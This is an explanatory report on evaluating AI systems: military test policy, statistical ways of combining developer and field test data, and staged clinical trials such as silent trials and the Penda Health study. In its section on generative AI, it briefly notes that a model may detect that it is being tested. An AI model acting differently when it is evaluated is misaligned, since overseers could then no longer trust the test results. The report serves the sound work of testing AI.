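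Developers are not allowed to see the independent set, so testers need access to the training data to check for overlap. The manual bars any "common instance" between the independent set and the others, but a test can meet this rule and still be poor. For example, two frames taken a second apart from the same video are different images, but they show the same launcher in the same light. If one is in the training set and the other is in the independent set, the model may succeed because it has memorised the scene. Testers would do better to put all the data from the same flight, place or date in one set.

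The programme manager and the test organisations appoint a trusted agent, a person or body that works with operational testers to choose the independent set and keep it from the developers. The manual does not require the agent to work outside the programme office. An agent who answers to the programme manager could come under pressure to release examples when a model is doing badly and a deadline is close.

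Secrecy alone won't keep the set independent if developers receive a score after every attempt. Suppose they submit 20 versions of the recogniser, each of which would be right on 80% of all relevant images. On a test of 100 images, chance moves a score up or down by a typical amount of

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 0.04,

or four percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will be about 87% on average, though no version is better than any other. Real versions share many of their mistakes, so the inflation would usually be smaller. The trusted agent can limit it by reporting scores rarely and by using fresh cases for the final decision.

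Fresh cases are expensive, and the manual allows synthetic data in the independent set, which is reasonable for dangerous or rare conditions. But if the same software generated the synthetic images for both training and the independent test, the model could score well by learning that software's quirks, and keeping the test set hidden would not reveal the problem.

### Whether users can predict and correct the system

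An accurate model can still cause problems if its users don't know when to doubt it. The Department of Defense's manual requires operational testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it leaves the conditions in which it is expected to work. They must also evaluate whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent a bad result.

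The manual lists these measures without setting methods or pass marks, so test teams have to design their own. To measure prediction, testers could show analysts a video clip, ask them whether the recogniser will find the launcher, and then reveal its answer. They would need to score the predictions separately for clips where the recogniser succeeds and clips where it fails. Otherwise, if the recogniser finds 90% of launchers, an analyst who always predicts success will be right 90% of the time without predicting a single failure.

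Correction is easier to measure if testers plant errors. In a hypothetical trial, they insert 40 false marks into a long simulated shift. The analysts notice 30 (75%) but correct only 24 (60%) before sending a report. A slow interface or a heavy workload may explain the six errors they noticed but didn't correct in time, while misplaced trust or poor training may explain the 10 they missed. A single accuracy figure for the whole team would not distinguish between these two kinds of failure.

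Analysts who suspect that testers have planted errors will look harder than they would on an ordinary night. Testers can reduce this effect by making the errors rare and the shifts long, but they then collect fewer results per hour.

The measures were immature when the Department wrote the manual. In 2023, the National Academies found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for measuring how well people and systems work together, though its testers had long studied pilots in cockpits. Two programmes could therefore both report that users "can interpret" an AI system after running quite different tests.

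### Retesting after fielding

Before the system enters service, the programme manager and the test organisations must agree on what will trigger another test. The Department of Defense's instruction gives the passage of time and substantial changes in the mission or environment as examples, and calls for clear, quantifiable criteria. The AI manual also calls for a plan to monitor the system and detect drift in the data it receives. Testers must also support ways of returning to an earlier version or a safer mode if performance becomes a problem.

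A team might require a new test of the recogniser after any change of camera, after any retraining, and at least every six months. It might also require one if more than 5% of a week's video differs strongly from the training data. These triggers are easy to check because the team doesn't need to know whether the recogniser's answers were right.

Some failures would not set them off. If the enemy starts hiding launchers under a new kind of netting, the video as a whole may look normal while the recogniser marks fewer launchers. The log would look the same if the enemy had moved its launchers elsewhere. To tell the two apart, people have to search a random sample of the unmarked video. This takes analysts' time, which the recogniser was supposed to save, so a busy unit will be tempted to drop the check.

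Triggers can also be too sensitive. If every small update requires a full operational test, developers may hold back useful fixes or bundle them into large releases whose faults are harder to trace. A sensible plan would rerun automated tests after every update and bring in users when the results or the size of the update suggest that the team's performance may have changed.

### Generative AI and reinforcement learning

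The AI manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers, because test methods are most mature there. It does not apply to generative AI, which produces text, images or code, or to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. The Department committed to updating the manual when test methods for these excluded types matured. Although it excludes generative AI, the manual tells testers to plan for hallucinations, which it defines as nonsensical or unfaithful generated content.

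This was a defensible choice in December 2024, but it leaves out chatbots and agents, which have since become the most widely used kind of AI. The general instruction still covers generative systems that the Department buys through its acquisition system, and programmes could use the AI manual's ideas voluntarily. The Pentagon's plan to revise its test policies by the end of 2026 may also narrow the gap.

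Extending the manual to the systems it excludes would also require changes to its tests. Testers can mark a recogniser's answer right or wrong, whereas a model that drafts a battle plan may produce several acceptable plans and some that only look acceptable. The model's training data may include much of the public internet, which makes overlap with a test set hard to rule out. The model may also detect that it is being tested. The measures of whether users can predict and correct the system would be easier to reuse, and they would matter at least as much for an agent that acts over several hours.

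### GAO's review of the policies

Programmes may not use a procedure for integrated testing even when one exists. In its December 2025 review, GAO compared the Pentagon's test policies with four practices it had found at leading companies: involving testers early, testing repeatedly as a product develops, using digital twins and digital threads, and continually asking users for feedback. A digital twin is a virtual copy of a particular system, kept up to date with the real one, and a digital thread connects the data from a product's design, testing and use.

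The policies reflected these practices best for software and urgent purchases, and largely omitted them for major weapons and the "middle tier" of rapid prototyping and fielding programmes, where the Pentagon spends most of its acquisition money. For example, Instruction 5000.98 involved testers in the acquisition strategy for all programmes but did not state whether they would have access to digital twins. It required repeated testing only for software, and asked for user feedback to improve the design only in urgent purchases. Users sit on every joint test team, but GAO wanted a defined process for getting their views throughout testing.

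GAO made 13 recommendations. Three of them went in similar form to the Secretary of Defense, the Air Force, the Army and the Navy, which makes 12:

- give testers a say in acquisition strategies, including access to digital twins and threads;
- plan repeated, integrated tests that use those tools;
- write agreements that set out how users will give feedback during testing.

The other recommendation was that the Pentagon's acquisition office require testers' input in its own policies. The Department agreed with seven recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The Army and Air Force accepted all of theirs, though the Air Force argued that its existing policy already met two of them. The test offices said they could not require testers' input into acquisition strategies until the acquisition office changed its rules, and that office agreed to change them.

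The Navy rejected the recommendation on user agreements, pointing out that its policy already requires programmes to work with fleet operators when choosing mission tasks, measures and conditions. GAO replied that this is not the same as an agreement for continuing feedback. GAO's argument is stronger here, because users who help choose the measures at the start may have no way to object when a later version makes their work harder.

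The Department also asked GAO to estimate the costs and savings of its recommendations, which GAO did not do. This criticism is fair. GAO examined policies and programme documents, not how weapons performed in the field, so its review can't establish how much the four practices would improve a system. The companies it studied also sell products that customers use every day, while a missile may spend most of its life in storage. In November 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered faster acquisition with less test oversight, too late for GAO to assess the effect.

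### Developers working beside users

Some military programmes have gone further than the policies require. Kessel Run, an Air Force programme, writes planning software for the centre that directs air operations. The Defense Science Board reports that Kessel Run has developer and operational testers working inside its development teams. On average, the programme delivered software once a week, and across all its applications a delivery went out every 3.3 hours. About eight hours passed between a developer committing new code and users running it.

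Kessel Run achieved this speed partly by accepting the risk of routinely releasing software before completing the formal developer and operational tests. It then used the faults that users found to guide the next version. It could do this because its software was not safety-critical and because the Air Force had certified the development environment, so each application did not need separate approval. The operational testers often judged progress against old requirements that no longer matched what users wanted.

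This approach works best when users can see a fault and report it. An officer will notice a frozen planning screen, but an analyst may never learn that the recogniser missed a launcher. The delivery figures measure how quickly Kessel Run worked, not whether air operations improved.

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps provides a case closer to the recogniser. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017, first used AI to find objects in drone video. It later produced the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors to help staff choose targets. According to the National Academies, Maven's tools reached Air Force systems already in service, outside the usual acquisition process. The corps tried the Maven Smart System in a series of exercises, where software engineers worked alongside soldiers and changed the product in response to what they saw.

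Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied the corps in 2024. She reported that in exercises a targeting cell of about 20 people could match the output of the cell of more than 2,000 used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This hundredfold difference in staff is the best-known figure about Maven, and it is large enough that some gain in efficiency is likely.

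However, the figure does not isolate the effect of the AI, because it compares an exercise with a war nearly two decades earlier, and communications, sensors and procedures had all changed in between. A fairer test would give comparable teams the same mission with and without the system. A cell can also process many targets quickly and still choose some of them wrongly. The corps had practised with the software repeatedly and had engineers at hand, so its results may not predict what a newly equipped unit would achieve. Exercise organisers also decide how well the enemy hides and how often communications fail. But they know where the targets are, so they can count the ones that everyone missed, which a unit at war usually can't do.

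## Combining developer and field data in one estimate

Even a well-planned test programme usually produces far more results from developer tests than from field (operational) tests. Developers can run thousands of tests cheaply, but field tests need real users and real conditions, so a team may have only a few dozen. Statisticians have several methods for combining the two kinds of data in one estimate, which differ mainly in their assumptions about the gap between the two settings.

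In a hypothetical example, a retailer tests an AI assistant that handles refund requests. The developers' staff type in 1,000 scripted requests, and the assistant gets 940 right (94%). Then 60 real customers use it, and a specialist finds that 45 of them received the correct refund (75%). The retailer wants to know how often the assistant will succeed with customers, and requires a success rate of at least 80%.

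### Simple pooling

The simplest method is to add the results together, which gives 985 successes in 1,060 tests, or 93%, with a 95% interval from about 91% to 94%. The field tests alone give an interval from about 63% to 84%, so the two intervals don't overlap.

The pooled figure applies to a mix of users in which 94% are the developers' own staff. Its narrow interval accounts only for random variation, so running more scripted requests would not bring the figure closer to the customers' experience.

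Using only the field tests avoids this error, but the 21-point interval is too wide to show whether the assistant meets the 80% requirement. It also seems wasteful to ignore 1,000 tests, because an assistant that failed half of the scripted requests would probably not do well with customers either.

### The power prior

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each possible success rate is before the new data arrive, and then updates it. The power prior, which the statisticians Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000, builds the prior from earlier data but counts each earlier result as only a fraction of a new one. The likelihood of the earlier data (how probable those data would be at each success rate) is raised to a power *a* between 0 and 1:

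prior ∝ (likelihood of the developer data)ᵃ × starting prior.

A common starting prior is Beta(1,1), which treats all success rates as equally plausible and has the same effect as adding one success and one failure. For the refund assistant, the estimate is then

(1 + 940*a* + 45) ÷ (2 + 1,000*a* + 60).

| Weight *a* | Field tests that the developer data count as | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
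| 0 | 0 | 74% | 63% to 84% |
| 0.02 | 20 | 79% | 70% to 87% |
| 0.05 | 50 | 83% | 76% to 89% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 93% | 91% to 94% |

The estimate reaches 80% at a weight of about 0.026. If two analysts, both trying to be cautious, chose weights of 0.02 and 0.05, they would therefore disagree about whether the assistant meets the requirement.

The right weight depends on how similar the two settings are. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives a formula for the weight that gives the best predictions on average:

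*a* = *d* ÷ (2*ND* + *d*).

Here *N* is the number of developer tests, and *d* is the number of unknown quantities in the model, which is 1 for a single success rate. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. For a developer success rate *p* and a field success rate *q*,

*D* = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)].

With a developer rate of 94% and a field rate of 75%, *D* is about 0.127 and the best weight is about 0.004. At that weight, the 1,000 developer tests count as about four field tests, and a million developer tests would count as no more. The combined estimate is 75%, almost the same as from the field tests alone. Even weights as small as 0.02 and 0.05 would be best only if the true field rates were about 87% and 90%, respectively, which are both above the field interval.

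This calculation is somewhat circular, because it needs the field rate that the analyst is trying to estimate. If the true rate is between 63% and 84%, the developer tests are worth 2 to 11 field tests, and the estimate stays between 75% and 77%. So the field data in this example are enough to rule out heavy borrowing from the developer tests.

The field data would not be sufficient if only six customers had used the assistant and five had succeeded. The interval would then run from 44% to 97%, so the success rate could be the same as in the developer tests or very different. Giving the developer data a weight of 0 would produce an estimate of 75%, and a weight of 1 would produce 94%. When field data are this scarce, the estimate depends almost entirely on the analyst's judgement about how similar the two settings are, yet this is also when analysts are most tempted to borrow from developer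 tests.

Analysts can also treat the weight as unknown and estimate it along with the model's other parameters, a method called the normalized power prior. This doesn't remove the problem, because one set of developer tests and one set of field tests provide only one comparison for estimating the weight. Reznik also cites proofs that the method discounts the earlier data even when the two settings are identical.

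*Bayesian Methods*, from the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), calls for weighting earlier data by their relevance and warns against priors so strong that field results can hardly change the estimate. It also requires the test plan to state how the analysis will use earlier data. Fixing the weight in advance prevents the same abuse as fixing the criteria for which data count. Showing the result under several weights lets readers see how much the estimate depends on that choice.

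### Hierarchical models and the Stryker vehicles

A power prior reduces the influence of developer data but does not correct their bias. A hierarchical model can correct it by analysing several related systems together. The model gives each system its own success rate but assumes that the rates follow a common pattern, which may include a typical drop between developer and field tests.

The refund assistant's odds of success fall from about 15.7 to 1 in developer tests to 3 to 1 in the field, roughly a fifth as high. Suppose that several earlier versions showed a similar fall. A new version that gets 96% of the scripted requests right (24 to 1) should then reach about 4.6 to 1 with customers, or 82%. As field results for the new version come in, the estimate moves towards that version's own record. Data from only one version would not show whether the fall was typical.

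One example comes from tests of the Stryker, a family of US Army armoured vehicles with a common chassis. *Statistical Methods for Combining Information* (Dickinson, Freeman and colleagues, 2015) analyses tests from 2003 on eight versions of the vehicle. The Army required an average of 1,000 miles between "system aborts", failures serious enough to take a vehicle out of service. In developer tests, the vehicles drove 192,793 miles with 131 aborts, or one every 1,472 miles. In a two-week operational test with representative crews, they drove 66,749 miles with 68 aborts, or one every 982 miles.

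The model gives each version its own average distance between aborts and assumes that moving to the field multiplies all of these averages by the same factor, δ. The estimate of δ is 0.83, meaning that the average distance between aborts was 17% shorter in the field. But its 95% interval runs from 0.53 to 1.26, so the data are also compatible with no drop. According to Dickinson and colleagues, drops of 20% to 50% are typical of vehicle programmes.

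| Vehicle | Field miles | Field aborts | Miles between aborts, field data alone | Miles between aborts, combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry carrier | 29,982 | 35 | 857 (616 to 1,230) | 1,302 (864 to 1,960) |
| Commander's vehicle | 8,494 | 1 | 8,494 (1,525 to 335,495) | 2,664 (1,291 to 5,346) |
| Medical evacuation vehicle | 1,967 | 0 | at least 657 | 2,529 (751 to 7,245) |

The commander's vehicle shows the benefit most clearly. Its field-only estimate of 8,494 miles comes from a single abort, and Fronczyk, Dickinson and Freeman point out in *Improving Reliability Estimates with Bayesian Hierarchical Models* that none of the six vehicles tested drove more than 2,000 miles. The developer tests had given less than 2,200 miles between aborts, and nobody had made major changes since, so the combined estimate is much more believable. The medical vehicle had no developer tests. Its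 estimate comes almost entirely from the other versions, and is only useful if the medical vehicle breaks down in much the same way as they do.

The infantry carrier's result is less reassuring. The vehicle had a fair amount of field data, which put it below the requirement, but the combined model puts it above and gives a wider interval. Besides adding developer data, the combined model lets the risk of an abort fall as a vehicle goes further without one, which the field-only analysis does not. Field vehicles drove shorter stretches, so the model can attribute some of their aborts to the higher early risk instead of field conditions. This is probably why δ is 0.83 when the raw totals give 0.67.

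Dickinson and colleagues describe the combined estimates as more accurate and more precise. The estimates are clearly more precise for vehicles with few aborts, but nobody knows the vehicles' true reliability, so the analysis can't show that the estimates are more accurate.

Assumptions can even determine the finding. For a made-up family of four vehicles, Fronczyk and colleagues used a model that required reliability to improve after each round of repairs. The model showed improvement in all four, while separate analyses of each phase showed it in only two. They acknowledge that the assumption made the result more definite. In *A Comparison of Bayesian Methods for Integrated Test and Evaluation* (2025), Krometis, Provost and colleagues later applied several methods to the Stryker data and also stressed that analysts must be able to justify their assumptions.

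A common δ would be harder to justify for many AI systems. Crews and rough roads wear out all vehicles in broadly similar ways, but a new kind of customer might make one version of an assistant fail often and barely affect another.

### Correcting an automated grader

Field data are often scarce because experts have to check each case, not because there are too few users. A language model could grade thousands of conversations overnight, but it would make mistakes. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that uses automated grades on many cases and corrects them with human grades on a random few.

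Suppose the 60 customers in the example were a random sample from a larger trial, and that nobody has checked the conversations of the other 2,000. An automated grader passes 1,640 of those 2,000, or 82%. It also grades the 60 checked conversations and passes 50 of them, while the specialist passes 45. The grader is therefore too generous by 5 in 60, or 8.3 percentage points. The corrected estimate is

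(grader's pass rate on unchecked cases) − (grader's pass rate − specialist's pass rate, on checked cases)

= 0.82 − (50/60 − 45/60) ≈ 0.74.

The interval has to allow for chance in both parts:

0.74 ± 1.96 × √(*v*₁/60 + *v*₂/2,000).

Here *v*₁ is the variance of the grader's errors on the checked cases and *v*₂ is the variance of its grades on the unchecked ones. If the grader wrongly passed six of the 60 checked cases and wrongly failed one, *v*₁ is about 0.11 and *v*₂ about 0.15, and the interval runs from 65% to 82%. The specialist's grades alone give an interval of 64% to 86%, so adding the automated grades improves precision about as much as checking another 39 conversations by hand. The automated grades without correction would give a narrower but wrong interval of 80% to 84%.

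Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 60 checked cases. Grading two million conversations instead of 2,000 would narrow the interval by less than a fifth of a point on each side, so the retailer would do better to pay for more human grades or improve the grader.

Using a poor automated grader can make the estimate less precise than using human grades alone. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) describes refinements that rely less on the automated grades when those grades carry little information. It also cites a result that, for normally distributed data, one such refinement helps only if the correlation between automated and human grades exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of human grades. This threshold is 0.13 with 60 human grades and 0.33 with 11.

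The method depends on the checked cases being a random sample. Suppose the specialist skips long, confusing conversations, which are also the ones the grader tends to pass by mistake. On the 60 easier conversations, the grader makes just one error, passing a case it should have failed. The correction shrinks to 1.7 points, and the estimate becomes 80%, with an interval from 77% to 84%. This interval is narrower than the correct one and misses the true rate if that rate is 75%. Testers could not detect the problem from the 60 grades. Song and colleagues note that the assumption of random sampling is largely untestable, so testers have to draw the sample at random and make sure that somebody grades every case in it.

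Although the developers' 1,000 scripted requests already have human grades, using them for the correction could make it too small, because a grader that is accurate on neat scripts may be too lenient on conversations with rambling customers. Tuning the grader on the same 60 cases that supply the correction causes a similar problem, since the grader will make fewer mistakes on those cases than on the rest.

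### Choosing where to run field tests

Testers can also use developer results to decide where to use their few field tests, without including those results in the final estimate. DOT&E's guidance recommends always using earlier data to choose test conditions, whether or not the analysis also borrows from that data. This is safer than pooling, because misleading developer results would waste some field tests but wouldn't necessarily bias the estimate.

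Suppose the developer tests had shown that the refund assistant struggles when a request covers several items. The testers might then split their 60 field tests equally between simple and complicated requests, although only a fifth of real requests are complicated:

| Type of request | Share of real requests | Successes in developer tests | Successes in field tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item | 80% | 776 of 800 (97%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
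| Several items | 20% | 164 of 200 (82%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |

The totals are still 940 of 1,000 and 45 of 60, but 75% is no longer a fair estimate of the field success rate, because the field tests contain too many complicated requests. Testers have to weight each type by its share of real use:

0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.84.

The same 45 successes in 60 tests now suggest that the assistant meets the requirement, although the 95% interval (75% to 93%) still includes rates below 80%. The estimate also depends on knowing what share of real requests cover several items. If that share were 40%, the estimate would be 78%.

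Concentrating on difficult cases makes the overall estimate slightly less precise. If the mix had matched real use, with 48 simple and 12 complicated requests, the margin of error for the overall rate would have been 8.8 points instead of 9.3, but the margin for complicated requests would have been 28 points instead of 18. The equal split is better if the retailer wants to know whether to send complicated requests to a person. Testers may also want extra tests of dangerous conditions, such as very large refunds, though by the rule of three, even 30 tests without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 10%.

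Testers should keep some field tests in conditions that look safe, because the developer results for those conditions may be wrong. *Resolution Is Not Accessibility* (2026) illustrates this with a model that classifies pictures of clothing and will also have to handle pictures rotated by 20 degrees. Labelling some upright and some rotated pictures brought the uncertainty about the model's overall performance within the target, which was impossible with upright pictures alone, however many were labelled.

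Testers can also select individual cases, for instance by sending a specialist the conversations where the automated grader's confidence is lowest. Each conversation then needs a known chance of selection, and the analysis weights it by one divided by that chance, so a conversation with a 1 in 10 chance counts ten times as much as one certain to be chosen. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that if testers use early results to set later chances, the observations are no longer independent, and ordinary confidence intervals may be invalid.

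Weighting can't correct for selection that depended on something nobody recorded. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of models that detect heart problems from electrical recordings, simulated cases where the decision to test a patient depended partly on a factor the models never saw. Weights calculated from the recorded data could not remove the resulting distortion. The same would happen if a retailer's staff chose which conversations to check partly by how angry the customer sounded on the phone, but kept only the text.

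### When to keep the results apart

Retraining the model is a common reason not to combine results. Developers can rerun the 1,000 scripted requests on the new version, so they have little reason to reuse the old results. But they can't rerun the test with the 60 customers in the same way, so they may want to keep that evidence. An unchanged score of 94% is not enough to justify keeping it, because the new version may fail on different requests. Comparing the two versions' answers to each request is a better check, though it covers only the scripted requests. After a large change, the retailer needs new field tests.

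The two sets of tests may also measure different outcomes. If the developers counted a success whenever the assistant quoted the right refund policy, while the specialist checked whether the customer received the right amount, weighting the results would not make them measure the same thing. The developers' measure might still help predict the specialist's, but only if both had been recorded for some of the same cases.

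Differences between test users and real users are the hardest to judge. The Stryker's test drivers and soldiers differed in skill and habits, but both drove the same vehicles, so it was reasonable to treat the difference as a change in how often things broke. Real customers of the refund assistant sometimes leave out the order number or misread a reply. The scripted users never do, so the developer tests can't contain failures from these causes. In the Oxford trial of medical advice, the models' scores similarly did not predict how well people would do when using them.

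The retailer can check whether developer scores rise and fall with field results across several versions or types of request. If they don't, the developer data are little help in estimating the field rate, and the retailer should report the two results separately, as 94% on scripts written by staff and 75% with customers (interval 63% to 84%).

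## How clinical AI is tested in stages, from stored records to live patients

Field results are scarce in most test programmes, and in medicine they are also risky to collect because a wrong answer may harm a patient. Researchers therefore introduce a new AI system in stages. They first test it on the records of people whose treatment is over, then run it on current patients without showing the results to the staff treating them, and only later let clinicians act on those results.

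### The six stages

A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, divides this process into six stages. The table applies them to a system that, like the triage assistant, warns staff about patients at risk.

| Stage | What goes in | What researchers measure | What should stop progress | What it can catch | What it can't catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
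| Stored records | Past cases from the developer's own sources | Accuracy, overall and by group of patients | Poor accuracy for any important group | A model that has learned little of use | Problems in other hospitals or with live data |
| Outside validation | Past cases from other hospitals or later years | The same, place by place | A large drop in some places | Dependence on one hospital's patients or equipment | Live data that arrive late or incomplete |
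| Silent trial | Live cases, with the output hidden | Accuracy, missing data, delays, number of alerts | A drop in accuracy, or more alerts than staff could handle | Broken data feeds and changed formats | How staff respond |
| Small supervised use | Live cases, with a few clinicians seeing the output | Errors, usability, how often users overrule the system | Harm, or advice that users ignore or follow blindly | Confusing screens and badly timed advice | Rare harms and modest effects on health |
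| Randomised trial | Patients or clinicians whom chance assigns to work with or without the system | Patients' outcomes, decisions, workload | No benefit, or harm that outweighs it | An accurate system that doesn't help | Rare harms, late effects, changes in later versions |
| Monitoring | Everyone treated after adoption | Accuracy, incidents, changes in patients and equipment | Results outside limits set in advance | Slow decline and rare failures | Whether the system caused a change, unless there is a comparison group |

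Cheap tests come first to eliminate bad systems before any patient is in danger. The drawback is that nobody can reliably tell before the fifth stage whether patients are better off.

Many products go on sale without reaching this stage. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* looked for published evidence on eye-image software in Europe, Australia and America. It found a randomised trial of LumineticsCore, which screens for diabetic eye disease, but at least four other products had only studies on stored images. Epic's sepsis model had also reached hundreds of hospitals before the Michigan team published its outside validation.

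### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the system receives each patient's data when staff would normally use it, and researchers later compare its hidden predictions with what happened. Nobody acts on the predictions, so they can't influence the outcomes, whereas the alerts in the 2026 study of Epic's model may have done so.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage, to predict which kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. Some cases clear up without treatment, but doctors can't easily tell which, so a child may have a scan every three to six months for several years. Some children also have tests that involve radiation and a catheter.

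The model had an AUC of 0.90 on stored images. Between August and December 2020, a separate research team ran it on images from 150 patients while the clinic carried on as usual. Its AUC fell to 0.50, no better than chance. At the chosen threshold, the model labelled every kidney as obstructed.

The researchers suspected three differences between the old and new data: the new patients were younger (35 weeks on average, compared with 61), the balance between left and right kidneys had shifted, and the images looked different. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, which had changed from JPEG to PNG. When the researchers also converted the new images to JPEG before the model read them, the AUC rose to 0.85.

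The researchers had used the first silent trial to repair the model, so that trial could no longer serve as an independent test. They retrained the model on all the data and ran a second silent trial with 202 patients, where the AUC was 0.91. Further testing on the original images would not have revealed the problem with the format.

The repaired model still raised many false alarms. In the second trial, 75 of the 711 kidney scans showed an obstruction. With a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 54%, the model flagged about 366 scans, and only about one in five of those had an obstruction. It would be more useful for ruling out an obstruction, since it correctly cleared about 343 scans and wrongly cleared about two.

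Kwong and colleagues also found that the model's sensitivity was above 90% in every group they checked. But only six of the obstructed scans came from girls. The model caught all six, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 39% for girls. A silent trial can be large enough overall and still provide very little evidence about a particular group.

A more recent project had a smaller drop. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, used a team of language-model agents to search doctors' notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. They measured the system's performance by F1, which combines the share of reported events that are real with the share of real events that the system reports. On 263 stored notes, the system scored at least 0.92 for detecting current side effects, for recording whether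 the doctor blamed the treatment, and for recording the doctor's certainty. In a three-month silent trial on 884 notes, its combined score for these tasks was 0.72. The researchers attribute the drop to changes in the patients and in how doctors wrote their notes.

They then gave 17 research staff 20 notes each to review, half with the system's suggestions and half without. The suggestions cut the median time per note from 428 seconds to 242. Staff also agreed with each other much more about how severe side effects were, but their severity judgments were not clearly more accurate. Some of the extra agreement may therefore have come from people accepting the same suggestion, right or wrong. This could not have shown up in the silent trial, because staff never saw the suggestions.

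There is no standard way to run a silent trial. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a *Nature Health* review that found huge variation in methods and measures. Some trials reported measures of no clinical use, and others gave no details of how the model performed in the clinic. The international project CANAIRI is developing guidance, and its leader, Melissa McCradden, would like silent trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) also describes the role of silent trials as unsettled.

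Requiring a silent trial would make sense for systems that read data the hospital already collects. The Toronto trial took five months, put no patient at risk and prevented a useless model from reaching the clinic. But a chatbot that interviews patients can't be tested silently, because the patient's answers depend on what it asks.

### First live use and the DECIDE-AI guideline

Developers of such a chatbot have to move from tests with actors or simulated patients to supervised conversations with real ones. The Boston study of AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, made this move. Live Well News reported no safety stops in the study's 98 conversations, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Schaekermann (2026) announced the results for Google in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. That possibility is worth testing,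 but this study could not test it because it had no comparison group.

DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, is a guideline for reporting this first live stage. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, 151 experts and 20 stakeholder groups took part in agreeing on it. It focuses on clinical usefulness, safety, human factors (how users' abilities, habits and workload affect the result) and preparation for larger trials.

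Under the guideline, researchers should report significant errors and malfunctions, and the risks these posed to patients. They should evaluate usability by a recognised method, and describe how often users disagreed with the system and why. They should also report what training users had and how their performance changed with experience. If clinicians need five minutes per case in the first week and two minutes in the sixth, for example, the average over six weeks describes neither beginners nor experienced users. Researchers should also report any changes they made to the system during the study, so that readers can tell which version produced the results.

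DECIDE-AI sets no pass mark, so a study can report every item properly and still describe a poor system. For later trials, SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol and CONSORT-AI covers the final report. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* recommends not waiting until a system's accuracy is established to study how clinicians review and overrule its advice. This is sensible because the findings may require a different interface.

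### An assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in Nairobi, redesigned its assistant, AI Consult, several times in this way. Most Penda patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then intern for one year. AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officers' notes for mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the assistant's development and effects.

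In the first version, from February 2024, clinicians pressed a button to ask for feedback. Penda's quality team audited 100 cases and found no harmful advice. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits, and often ignored correct advice. In the second version, the model ran in the background. A green tick meant no concerns, a yellow bell marked advice that clinicians could choose to open, and a red pop-up appeared for serious problems, which clinicians had to acknowledge.

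Tests with users changed many details. Penda had considered running the model when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The final version ran whenever the clinician finished a section of the record. Before Penda added the green tick, clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. Red alerts about gaps in the patient's history were reasonable but too frequent for a busy clinic, so Penda made them less strict.

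Another problem appeared only after launch. When Penda's staff shadowed clinicians at work, they saw that advice was arriving late. Waits grew longer as more clinicians used the tool at once. Engineers rewrote the software to bring the average wait below three seconds.

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. It ran silently for the other half, so the researchers could count the alerts those clinicians would have seen. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so the clinicians who could see the alerts were mostly not acting on them.

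Penda responded with coaching. In each clinic, a colleague who used the tool well helped the others, and clinicians learned how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with everyone else's. Some had been writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. The share of visits with unresolved alerts fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other.

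Independent physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. The table gives the relative reduction in errors, with 95% intervals. A negative figure would mean more errors with the tool.

| Type of error | First month | After the fixes and coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% (5% to 27%) | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Choosing tests | 14% (3% to 24%) | 10% (1% to 19%) |
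| Diagnosis | 6% (−6% to 17%) | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 4% (−3% to 11%) | 13% (7% to 18%) |

Three of the four effects grew, so Penda's development work based on actual use probably helped. But the intervals overlap, and a rough calculation from them suggests that chance could explain the increases for diagnosis and treatment. The study also can't separate the effects of coaching, faster software and practice. The fall in unresolved alerts is clearer, though clinicians who know that managers are tracking this number may reduce it without improving care as much.

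The 16% reduction in diagnostic errors means about one fewer error in every 18 visits. Korom and colleagues give the total number of visits as 39,849, although their two groups add up to 39,579. A more important weakness is that the physicians rated written notes, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could improve the ratings even if patients received the same care. Two physicians rating the same visit also often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

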